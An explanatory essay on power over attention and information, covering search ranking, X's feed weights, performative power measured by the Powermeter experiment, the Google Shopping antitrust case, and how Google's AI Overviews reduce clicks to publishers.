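# Power through control of attention and information in societies that rely on AI

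## What power over attention and information means

Informational power is the ability to change what other people do by controlling what they notice, what they know or what anyone can predict about them. Censors, newspaper editors and spymasters had some of it long before computers. In societies that rely on AI, much of it belongs to the companies that run search engines, social media feeds and AI assistants, and to the governments that direct or regulate those companies. A gatekeeper is a person, firm, state or system that selects or ranks what reaches many other people.

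In *Taking the Battle for Human Attention Seriously* (Social Europe, 2026), the former French presidential adviser Jacques Attali argues that power now lies in human attention as well as in territory, capital and technology, and that states compete for that attention. His piece is an opinion essay and contains no measurements. How much of his claim to accept depends on how strong power over attention and information is, whether it lasts, and what could distribute it more widely.

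### Power and scarce attention

Most discussions of power start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that someone in a social relationship will be "in a position to carry out his own will despite resistance". His definition allows any basis for this probability, so a place at the top of a search page can be a source of power, as an army can. Weber thought the concept too broad for much of his own work, so he also defined a narrower one, *Herrschaft* (authority), as the probability that a group of people will obey a command. Informational power is mostly not *Herrschaft*, since nobody orders a reader to click on the first result. The closest case in Weber is the monopolist, who can dictate terms to trading partners without giving orders. Weber did not call this *Herrschaft*, though he acknowledged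 that there is no sharp line between the two.

His definition fits awkwardly here because a person who never learns that a page exists does not resist its absence. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) uses a test that fits this case better, in which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can help or harm him directly, change his options, or change his beliefs and desires. Lazar distinguishes this "power over" from "power to", the ability to get things done. An assistant that drafts a legal letter for someone who cannot afford a lawyer gives that person power to do something, while the company that decides which letters the assistant will draft has power over its users. Older theories classify power differently, by land, wealth or culture.

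Selection matters so much because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist, made this argument in a 1971 essay that the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes at length. His neighbours had bought their daughter two rabbits, one male and one female, and he observed that a world rich in rabbits is a world poor in lettuce. In the same way, he wrote, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader, and Simon suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out the price of their newspaper. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, adds Simon's story of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought much faster printers,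 apparently without asking whether the minister and his staff could read any faster.

Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) argue in *Push and Pull* that past a certain scale, people cannot look at everything, so someone or something has to curate information for them, and that whoever controls the search process gains influence.

*Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) disputes the picture of attention as a fixed stock. It points out that psychologists looked for an upper limit on mental processing and did not find one, though they did find interference between tasks that overlap in time. The paper favours the view that people select because they have one body and must keep a course of action coherent, and that their surroundings do much to shape what they select. This is a serious objection to Simon's psychology, but it does little to weaken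 the argument about power. Nobody can read two articles at once on either account, and if designed surroundings help to make attention scarce, the designers have more influence than Simon supposed. For the argument about power, it is enough to define attention as the limited time and mental effort a person can give to some information at the expense of other information.

The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who replied to Simon at the 1971 session, divided attention into a series of operations, which Caulfield lists: recognising what deserves notice, tracking it, interpreting it, deciding on a response, carrying the response out, and learning from the result. Controlling the first operations does not guarantee control over the later ones. For example, a newspaper can put a story in front of a million people who then do nothing about it.

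### Four things that often run together

Directing attention means deciding what other people notice, and it doesn't require secret information. A front-page editor may use only facts that anyone could look up and still determine what a city talks about that morning.

Holding information that others lack differs from controlling attention, because its value often depends on showing people nothing. Lazar mentions employers who use software to monitor staff communications for rule breaches. Such an employer learns a lot about its workers without changing anything they read.

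Predictive capacity is the ability to use data, models and computation to forecast events and people's behaviour. Lenders use it to estimate who will repay, and insurers use it to set premiums. Forecasting is different from steering, which means changing people's behaviour through what a system shows or predicts. A shop can correctly predict that a customer will buy an umbrella without causing the purchase. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence of an ability to steer, but people who write about the power of large platforms often confuse the two.

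Computing capacity is the chips, energy and software available to train and run AI systems. A company that rents out data centres may have no audience and know nothing about the people its customers reach, but it can still have power over those customers because it sets the price of computing capacity and controls access to it.

The four are easy to confuse because one firm can have them all. Each can also help build the others. González de la Torre and colleagues describe platforms that collect data from use, test two versions of a feature on large numbers of real users, keep the version that better holds users' attention, and so collect more data. But a firm can also have some of the four without the others, and a remedy for one may not affect the rest. For example, a platform that publishes its ranking formula still keeps its data and chips.

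### How search engines, feeds and assistants choose

Ranking is the ordering of results, posts or sources by an algorithm, and it largely decides what people see. Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same steps on most platforms: give each item a score for the particular user, sort by score, and arrange the screen so that the eye goes to the top. They write the value of an ordering to the user as

U = Σ δₙ · u(φₙ, θ)

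where φₙ is the item in place n, u is what that item is worth to a user of type θ, and δₙ is a discount for being further down. A common choice for the discount is 1/log₂(n+1), which gives 1 for the top place, 0.5 for the third and about 0.29 for the tenth. A page that drops from first to tenth loses some seven tenths of its weight although not a word of it has changed. The discount is a modelling convention and no measurement of what users actually do.

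According to Google's own account, *Automatically generating and ranking results*, its search engine first interprets the query, correcting spelling and matching synonyms, so that a search for how to "change" a laptop's brightness finds a page about how to "adjust" it. It then looks for relevant pages using keywords and aggregated data on earlier users' behaviour. Among these, it favours pages that seem expert and trustworthy, for example because prominent websites link to them, and pages that load quickly and work on a phone. Location, past searches and settings also affect the results, so "football" brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London. The weight given to each factor depends on the query; freshness, for example, matters more for news than for a dictionary definition. Google also says that political leaning does not affect ranking and that nobody can pay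 for a better place among the unpaid results.

A recommendation feed gets no question from the user, so it has to estimate what will interest them. The social network X has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, along with documentation of the steps (X, 2026). The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others that a model picks from the whole network because they resemble what the user has engaged with before. It removes duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A second model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of about fifteen actions on each remaining post, such as liking, replying to, reposting, lingering on, muting or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, marks down repeated authors, and shows the posts with the highest totals. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language report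 *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes how X released the working weights in August, when copying a post's link counted forty times as much as a like. The commentator Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reads a later release as giving a like 0.708 points and a tap on "not interested" minus 55.72. At those values, a 0.5% chance of a tap on "not interested" almost cancels a 40% chance of a like.

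An AI answer is text that an AI system writes in reply to a question, shown above a list of links to sources or instead of it. The assistant may draw on what the model learned in training, or fetch pages and work from those. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that older search engines could only reorder whole pages, whereas an AI tool can extract passages from many pages, rank them and recombine them, usually without the advertising, branding and original context. If the user reads the whole answer, the discount changes so that everything in the answer has a weight of 1 and everything left out has a weight of 0. Assistants also select by refusing requests. Lazar notes that developers apply vague terms of service automatically, with no appeal, and that this removes options from users even where the purpose is safety. An assistant that explains a matter and recommends what to do about it also goes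 further along Deutsch's series than a list of links does, into interpretation and the choice of a response.

### Having power and using it

Weber defines power by what someone is in a position to do, so a gatekeeper can have power without using it. Google's statement that it never manipulates results for political ends may be true, but it describes only how the company behaves, not how far it could influence its users. One measure of that capacity is performative power, the largest average change a platform could cause in its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm.

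X's use of this power is unusually easy to follow, although its users had no vote on it. By Mick's reading, X changed the weight on "not interested" in several steps, from minus 43.2 in August to minus 55.72 in a release after late November, but left the weight on likes unchanged. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X's owner Elon Musk said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading.

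People often do not know when a system has limited their reach. If a post reaches nobody, its author cannot tell whether it was dull or the system restricted it. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their*, reported in August that X was testing a way for users to check. Even published code leaves much unexplained. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued in January that a bias programmers once wrote into the code can now be in the trained model, which has learned from past clicks and replies that anger attracts a response. X has since published the weights that were missing at the time, but they do not reveal what the model has learned. Wiedemann gave an expert judgement and did not measure the feed. His point is still relevant to the definition because a gatekeeper can change what people do through a goal it set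 for other reasons, without intending that effect.

The size of an audience is a poor guide to how much power someone has over it. Weber describes a Bedouin chief who levies contributions on the caravans that pass his stronghold. The travellers belong to no group of his and change from week to week, but he controls them because they have to pass. If a second road opened, the same number would pass for a while, but he could demand much less of them. Weber also observed that people may submit because they have "no acceptable alternative", which is what makes an audience captive. On X, the "For You" feed is the default, but a user can switch to posts from followed accounts only, or leave. How captive these users are depends on what they would lose by leaving. A small firm's staff, who must work through one internal assistant, may be more captive than the millions who use a popular app out of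 habit.

### Concentration and who holds the power

Concentration here means that few holders have power over many people, whereas economists usually measure it by shares of sales. Lazar suggests weighing it along with the degree and scope of the power. Degree is how large and robust the power's effects on a person are, and scope is how much of that person's life it touches. Slight power over each individual can add up. In an evenly divided electorate of ten million, a gatekeeper that could switch the vote of one person in two hundred would switch 50,000 votes and create a margin of 100,000. Lazar raises this sort of case as a possibility, and experiments would be needed to find out whether any platform can do it.

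Concentration also has a drawback even when those in control mean well. Deutsch replied to Simon that filters need some redundancy, because a single bottleneck can eliminate information that somebody needed. For example, ten mediocre editors who make different mistakes may let through information that one excellent editor misses.

Firms are the obvious holders of this power. Lazar classes a firm as a group, which has rules for membership and for making decisions, and its users as a mere aggregate, which cannot decide anything together. This difference already gives the firm an advantage over its users. An individual owner can also hold the power if he alone can decide what a feed aims at. States hold it in different ways. Attali contrasts the United States, which relies on private platforms with worldwide reach, with China, which tightly controls a domestic system, and with Europe, which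 has few large platforms and mainly regulates foreign ones. Regulators do not choose posts themselves, but they can change the rules for those who do.

Whether AI systems themselves hold power is disputed. Lazar's rough test is that something very likely has power over a person if it can affect that person substantially, could act otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users, and treats this as separate from whether they are conscious or morally responsible. The control condition is the hardest to apply. A company that can retrain or withdraw its assistant seems to hold the power itself, with the assistant as its instrument. But nobody at the company reads each answer before it goes out, and nobody at X decides which post a given user sees next. The more of these choices a company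 can neither foresee nor correct in time, the stronger the case that the system holds power too.

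## How search ranking directs attention

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes a search in three steps: a person types a query, the engine arranges results, advertisements and boxes on the screen, and the person clicks on something. The engine controls the second step. Its arrangement affects which sites get clicks because people read only part of the page and trust the engine to put good results at the top. If people had fixed preferences and looked until they found the best match, a site would get as many clicks in tenth place as in first.

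The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), a press release on its case against Google, reports that on desktop computers, the ten unpaid results on the first page get about 95% of all clicks on unpaid results. The top result gets about 35%, and the first result on page two gets about 1%. These shares do not measure the effect of position, because the search engine puts pages at the top partly because people want them. Any log of past clicks has this problem. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) simulates swapping two nearly identical products in search results, and treats the estimated effect of position as an upper limit because the old ranking reflected whatever the system already knew about the products. Isolating the effect of position requires moving a page without changing anything else.

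### Performative power

Regulators usually judge a firm's power by its prices or its share of a market. Both work badly for a search engine, which charges readers nothing and competes in a market whose boundaries nobody agrees on. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed performative power as an alternative. Their formula for it is

P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

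Here U is the set of users, and z(u) is what user u currently does. F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as adopting new ranking algorithms, and z_f(u) is what user u would do if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the distance between the two behaviours, and E averages over chance. The supremum, sup, gives the largest average effect of any action in F.

Suppose z(u) is the number of minutes a viewer spends each day on a certain kind of video, and the most disruptive change the platform could make would add 20 minutes for half of its viewers and subtract 10 for the rest. The platform's performative power is then 15 minutes a day, even though average viewing would rise by only 5 minutes, because performative power is the average size of each viewer's change, regardless of direction.

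An investigator has to choose the users, the behaviour and the actions before applying the formula, and different choices measure different relationships. For example, a video platform may have great power over video makers, who adjust length and titles to suit its ranking, but much less over viewers. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm. A regulator can use a high value to decide where to look, but needs further argument to show that anyone is worse off.

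To find what raises or lowers this power, the paper models people who adapt to an algorithm to get a favourable decision, as a video maker might to get a recommendation. A favourable decision is worth γ to them, and their best alternative is worth β. The surplus, Δγ = max(0, γ − β), is the most effort anyone will put into adapting. A firm can therefore push each person only as far as that person can move with effort Δγ, and the average of these furthest moves is a ceiling on the firm's power, P. A simpler bound follows, P ≤ 2L·Δγ, where L is the largest change in behaviour that one unit of effort can produce. If the alternative is as good as the service, Δγ is zero and so is the firm's power, even if the firm is a monopolist.

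A monopolist reaches the limit of its power to change people's behaviour if it can set a separate rule for each person, because it can then ask each person for the most they are willing to do. If one rule applies to everybody, some people already meet it and others are too far from meeting it to try, so neither group changes.

Competition can remove this power entirely. In the two-firm version of the model, people always choose the firm that gives them the better deal, and neither firm adopts a rule that loses it money. Both firms end up with the lowest requirement they can afford. If one asked for more, its users would switch to the other and carry on as before, so neither firm can change anyone's behaviour. Bertrand competition follows the same pattern, with two sellers of identical goods being enough to drive the price down to cost. The result depends on the firms being perfect substitutes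 and acting separately, and firms that collude can regain the power of a monopolist.

People do not seem to treat search engines as perfect substitutes. *Market or Markets?* (Hu, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) tracked the browsing of 926 US residents from August to December 2020. Google received 71.8% of their searches on general search engines and Bing 23.8%, although both are free and easy to reach. An older study it cites found that people switched between engines in only 4% of search sessions. People who are content with Google would also rarely switch, so low switching does not prove that users are captive. But the paper also reports that Google pays Apple $12 billion a year to be the default engine on Apple's mobile devices, which would make little sense if everyone always chose the better engine.

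### From one swap to a lower bound

It is impossible to test every algorithm a firm might adopt, but the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P, because the formula takes the largest effect over all possible actions. Hardt and colleagues choose the swap of the first two items. A ranking algorithm gives each item a score, so an adjustment just large enough to close the gap between the top two scores can reverse the order of those items for every user. If b is the resulting fall in the share of users who choose the item that was originally on top, then P ≥ b.

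Performative power, P, may be much larger than b. A change other than the one b measures may affect users more, and opposite reactions from different users cancel out in b but not in P. The proof also assumes that what one user sees does not affect what another user does. This is reasonable for searches over a short period, since people rarely see each other's clicks, but less reasonable for a social feed.

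The paper applies the bound to a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Search engines order advertisements by a score, and the researchers compared advertisements whose scores fell just above and just below the threshold for the first slot, which should be nearly alike apart from their position. An advertisement in slot 2 got 23.3 clicks per thousand appearances, and moving to slot 1 added 4.8, a 21% increase. Hardt and colleagues call this a substantial ability to shape what people click on. The effect is substantial for an advertiser, but the guaranteed minimum is only about five searches in a thousand.

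### The Powermeter experiment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured the same effect for ordinary search results, without Google's help. They wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged results on the user's own computer. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension kept the page hidden while it chose an arrangement at random and moved or hid items to match. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice.

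On Google, the extension used six altered arrangements, with the original page for comparison. Three swapped two of the top three results. The other three hid the shopping boxes, either alone or together with advertisements, and one of these also swapped results. Someone who repeated a search or reloaded the page saw the same arrangement again. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the query or the site.

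Eighty-five people took part between September 2023 and January 2024 and made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, because people may behave unusually when they know they are being watched, and clicks for which the software could not reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google. The top result got 43% of clicks on the unaltered page and 24% when it appeared one place lower. That is a drop of about 44%, the figure in the paper's results section, though the introduction gives 42%.

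| Change to the page | Google searches | Clicks lost by the original top result |
|---|---|---|
| One place lower | All | 44% |
| Two places lower | All | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added | With a shopping box | 23% |
| Advertisements and box added | With a shopping box | 44% |
| One place lower, box added | With a shopping box | 53% |
| One place lower, advertisements and box added | With a shopping box | 66% |

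The 66% therefore reflects both a demotion and extra items on the page, and it applies only to searches where Google itself shows a shopping box. These searches made up 3.2% of the total, or between 1,450 and 1,850 clicks spread over seven arrangements, so the 66% is much less certain than the 44%.

Clicks fell more steeply with rank than the discount in the usual ranking formula, 1/log₂(n+1). Under that discount, a page would keep 63% of its weight in second place and 50% in third. In the experiment, the top result kept about 56% of its clicks when moved to second place and 37% when moved to third. The effect is also far larger than in the advertising study, where an advertisement that dropped from slot 1 to slot 2 would lose about 17% of its clicks. The lower bound on performative power rises from 0.0048 clicks per search to 0.19.

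Whichever of the top three pages stood first got the most clicks, but Google's own first choice got more clicks there than either of the others did, so people were not following the order blindly. Demoting a page had a larger effect for queries with more candidate results. The researchers suspect that the leading pages for these queries are closer in quality, though this part of their analysis shows only a correlation. If they are right, ranking has the most influence when the leading pages would serve readers about equally well, but the owners of those pages still care a great deal which one gets the click.

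Boxes and advertisements affect where people click even when the order of results stays the same. A shopping box took 22.4% of clicks where it appeared, mostly from unpaid results, and advertisements took close to 30% where they appeared. A natural experiment by Benjamin Edelman and Zhenyu Lai, which Hu and colleagues summarise, suggests that such features can leave businesses paying for more of their visitors from Google. When Google displayed its own flight service, unpaid clicks to online travel agencies fell by 55% and paid clicks rose by 65%.

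It is uncertain how far the Powermeter figures apply to other people. The 85 participants were volunteers whom the researchers recruited personally or by email, and all of them used Chrome, so they do not represent the public. The drop looked even larger on Bing, but that result is based on about 600 searches. The European Commission had earlier found that clicks fall by about half when the first result moves to third place. That drop is in the same range and comes from different users, which gives the Powermeter figures some support.

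The experiment also measures only immediate reactions, on the assumption that an altered page does not change how someone behaves in the next search. That is plausible for rare and small changes. If Google put worse pages on top every day, users might scroll further, trust it less or leave. The Commission once had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because it damaged the quality of results. Long-run effects could also be larger than immediate ones, since ranking systems learn from what people do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a change to at most one in 400 recommendations on a video platform raised use for weeks because the recommender adapted.

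Ranking can also change what people click on without changing what they believe. A reader who clicks on the second result instead of the first may find the same facts there, and Powermeter did not record what people read, bought or came to think. Researchers have tested effects on opinion separately, with experiments on feeds and on persuasion.

### The Google Shopping case

Powermeter's arrangements are a milder version of what Google did to rival shopping sites. Google entered price comparison in Europe in 2004 with a service called Froogle, and wrote in an internal document in 2006 that "Froogle simply doesn't work". From 2008, according to the European Commission, Google placed its own service at or near the top of the search results and demoted competing services using criteria it did not apply to its own. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four.

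The Commission found that traffic to some rival sites fell suddenly, by 85% in the United Kingdom, 80% in France and as much as 92% in Germany, and concluded that other factors could not explain the drops. These losses are larger than any in the Powermeter experiment, as expected when a site moves by whole pages rather than one or two places. Traffic to Google's own service rose 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany, but these multiples are harder to interpret because they depend on how little traffic the service had at the start. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

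The courts upheld the fine but narrowed the finding. The General Court, the EU's lower court, found it unproven that Google's conduct had even potential effects on competition among general search engines, and annulled that part of the decision. The Court of Justice (2024) then dismissed Google's appeal. It held that Google's conduct was discriminatory in the circumstances of this case, although a dominant firm does not automatically break the law by favouring its own services. The judgments therefore support the claim that ranking gave Google power over a neighbouring market, but they do not establish that this conduct strengthened its dominance in general search.

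Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a thought experiment to connect their measurements to the case. They suppose that 80% of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. They take 66% as the loss from first place and assume the loss from second place is a fifth smaller. If the smaller loss applies to both places, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The 80% has some basis, since the Commission in its decision put Google's share of traffic to comparison sites as high as 82%. The 70% is only an assumption, and the 66% comes from the small group of searches with a shopping box.

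Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, conclude more generally that to have much power over attention, a firm needs both strong influence over clicks on its own pages and a large share of the traffic. A newspaper that gets only 5% of its readers from Google would lose about 3% of its total readers even if a demotion reduced its clicks there by 66%. Google disputes its power on the second point, arguing that people look for flights on Kayak and for products on Amazon. Browsing data from Hu and colleagues give this argument limited support. In 24 of the 30 largest subject areas, participants began more than half of their search sessions on a Google product, though some went on to a specialised site afterwards.

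The 2017 decision required Google to treat rival shopping services equally, but whether the company's remedy worked is still disputed. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google told a tribunal in June 2026 that it had ended the practice. A Stockholm court reached the opposite conclusion in a damages case over harm to comparison shopping, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*.

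The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest platforms, bars these "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from other firms, whether or not the effects have been measured. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced that €460 million of the €890 million was for favouring Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. PPC Land reports that the full decision covers nine services, including a solitaire game, and counts pictures, extra information and interactive features as part of ranking. Alphabet, Google's parent company, objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm, and the Commission replied that the law does not require any. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also means that a breach does not show how much power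 the ranking gave the platform.

*Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Google changed its European results in September 2026 so that rivals such as Expedia and Booking.com can appear before its own services. Google warned that the quality of results would fall, but *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind that warning comes from Google. Outside researchers could check part of the warning with a browser extension like Powermeter, which could show some users the old layout and others the new one so that researchers can compare what they click. The European Commission has not yet settled how the rule requiring this change applies to the AI answers that Google shows with its search results, and was still discussing this with the company in July.

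## What changes when AI systems answer instead of linking

A search engine that answers a question itself has to decide what to say as well as which pages to put first. Google's AI Overviews, short summaries that usually appear above all other results, are probably the most widely seen answers of this kind. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's own figure of more than 2 billion users. These users did not have to choose the feature, because it comes with ordinary searches, whereas people have to open ChatGPT to get an answer from it.

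### How an AI answer is assembled

Google's systems first determine whether a query should get an AI overview. If so, they retrieve web pages and entries from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. A custom version of Google's Gemini model then writes a summary from this material, with links to pages that should support it. Google sets the rules for every step and publishes few of them, so Xu and colleagues studied the results from outside. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, their automated browser ran 55,393 trending US searches and saved the overviews, the pages they cited and the ordinary results.

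Overviews appeared for 13.7% of trending queries overall, including 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Only about one in thirteen of these queries was a question, so people may well see overviews more often in everyday searches. Overviews appeared less often for politically sensitive subjects. Google says it holds them back on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but it does not publish the criteria. This policy limits how much of what people read about politics is Google's own text, though Google could relax it at any time.

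The sources cited in an answer differ in part from the results listed below it. Of the domains that the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Google may have found some of them further down its ranking or through a related search, so the figure does not prove that an entirely separate system picks the sources. But a publisher at the top of the results cannot count on being cited in the answer. On a numerical credibility score, the cited sites did better on average than the first-page results, although an earlier study by Sinan Aral and colleagues, which sorted sites into broad classes, found the opposite.

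The model can also misreport a good source. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. About 4% of the claims conflicted with those pages, and another 7% had no counterpart in the text the researchers could retrieve, though some of that 7% may reflect gaps in the retrieval. Claims from credible sites failed the check about as often as claims from less credible ones, so choosing better sources would not be enough to fix the problem. Other AI search tools seem to do worse. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation, which used a stricter test than their own, in which 50% to 90% of statements were not fully supported by the cited sources.

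### What the reader can compare

A ranked list shows around ten titles from different sites, and a reader who expected a certain newspaper can notice that it is missing or far down. An AI overview gives no sign of what it left out. In spring 2025, Google highlighted up to three sources next to the overview's text on a desktop, and on a phone it might show none until the user tapped "Show more".

Few people follow these links. The Pew Research Center recorded a month of browsing by a panel of 900 US adults, recruited to be as representative of the country as possible. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was an overview and in 15% when there was none. They closed the browser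 after 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without.

The panel data cannot show that the overviews caused these differences. Overviews appear more often for long queries and questions, which people might abandon sooner even without an overview. The researchers still found the differences after controlling for the form of the query and each person's habits, but they could not control for everything. The searches took place in March 2025 and the researchers collected the results pages in April, so they may have misjudged which searches had shown an overview.

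Before overviews existed, most people given a ranked list did not open several pages and compare them, as the 15% figure also indicates, and many read only the titles and extracts on the results page. Overviews mainly take away the opportunity to compare, which a minority of readers used.

### The Agarwal and Sen experiment

Measuring the effects of overviews requires removing them at random. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with a browser extension, much as Powermeter had done with rankings. They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer, and their browsing history had to show regular use of the web. Their registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), was for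 about 1,500 people, and 1,065 took part.

The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups for two weeks. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched. The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced an overview for about 42% of them.

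| Type of search | Measure | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced an overview | Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced an overview | Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overview at the top of the page | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
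| Overview lower down | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Going from 0.61 to 0.38 is a 38% drop. PPC Land reports that the figure became 39.8% when the researchers revised the paper in June. The bottom row of the table serves as a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small difference between the groups there is within the range of chance.

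Overviews had an effect only when they appeared at the top of the results page, as more than 80% of them did. With an overview there, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 without it, a loss of roughly half. The top page in the Powermeter experiment lost about the same share of its clicks when it dropped one place. However, Google does not place overviews at random, so the searches where it puts them lower down may be ones where people would have clicked anyway.

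Google can choose whether to show overviews, so the experiment gives another lower bound on its performative power. Across all searches, with and without an overview, people made 0.52 outside clicks per search in the ordinary group and 0.64 in the group without overviews. Google's performative power over this behaviour is therefore at least 0.12 clicks per search for these users. Powermeter's figure of 0.19 is for clicks on one particular result, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

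Fewer clicks would be justified if readers were better off, but the experiment found no sign of this. In a survey at the end, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. This rules out a benefit large enough for people to miss when it disappears. But over 95% of people in both groups had noticed no change to their search page or were unsure, and a general rating after two weeks could easily fail to reflect a few seconds saved on each search. The survey also did not test whether people had found correct answers. Radsch (2026) therefore goes too far in *No Cure Without Evidence?* by concluding that overviews "give users nothing".

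In a later summary of their results, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked through to an outside site stayed about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not Google had shown overviews. This does not support Google's argument that overviews send sites fewer but better visitors. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks, so a publisher whose work Google cites gets little traffic in return. People searched about equally often with and without overviews, though the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a difference of 10% in either direction.

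AI Mode had a larger effect, with 0.36 outside clicks per search. But many people in that group removed the extension or installed another one to restore plain results, and those who stayed rated their searches only about 3 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen treat this comparison as exploratory because people who kept using AI Mode for two weeks may differ from those who did not. All of the results come from desktop computers. Overviews fill more of a phone screen, so the effect there could well be larger.

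### Publishers' own figures

Publishers report heavier losses than the experiment suggests. They also benefit from showing harm, because they want payment from Google or rules such as a right to keep their pages out of AI answers. Among the claims listed by Xu and colleagues, the music site Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Cases like these become known because they are extreme. In a survey of large publishers by their trade association, Digital Content Next, the median year-on-year fall in visits from Google Search was 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025.

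The broadest figures come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Across more than 2,500 sites, visits from Google's unpaid results fell by 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). These measurements do not show what caused the fall. In the experiment, overviews reduced clicks by about 19% averaged over all searches. They were already common in the United States in November 2024, and Google mostly leaves them out of searches for hard news. Unless overviews reduce visits to news sites far more than to other sites, something else must explain part of the fall, such as people searching less or Google changing its ranking.

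The same caution applies to Reach, a British newspaper group, which told investors that visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, had dropped by 46% in half a year. Reach's chief executive blamed the feed's new preference for videos and users' posts, not AI answers. Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan, who have less at stake than publishers, studied Wikipedia. They compared English articles with the same articles in languages where readers presumably did not see overviews, and estimated that overviews had reduced traffic to the English ones by about 15%. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but Xu and colleagues found advertisements on at least half of the pages that overviews cite, and those pages lose income when they lose visits.

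### How many people get news from assistants

AI assistants are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveyed people in 48 countries and territories for its 2026 report, and 10% said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called it their main source, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use doubled in South Korea, to 14%, and was lowest in the United Kingdom, at 4%. Press Gazette puts the United States at 6%, the same as the year before, though a later Pew survey, Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026), found an increase.

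Looking only at news understates how much of people's information AI selects, because someone who asks an assistant about a tax rule or a vaccine would probably not count that as news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a second Reuters Institute survey, in which 38% of people had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024, and 57% had seen an AI answer in a search engine.

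People seem to use assistants because they are convenient. When Simon and his colleagues asked users for their reasons, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% chose more reliable information. In the Pew survey, 57% of Americans who use assistants for news said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. In the Digital News Report, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which is far higher than the 1% that Pew measured for overviews. Chatbot users are keener on news than most people and may check more, but people also tend to overstate such habits, as the Reuters Institute warns.

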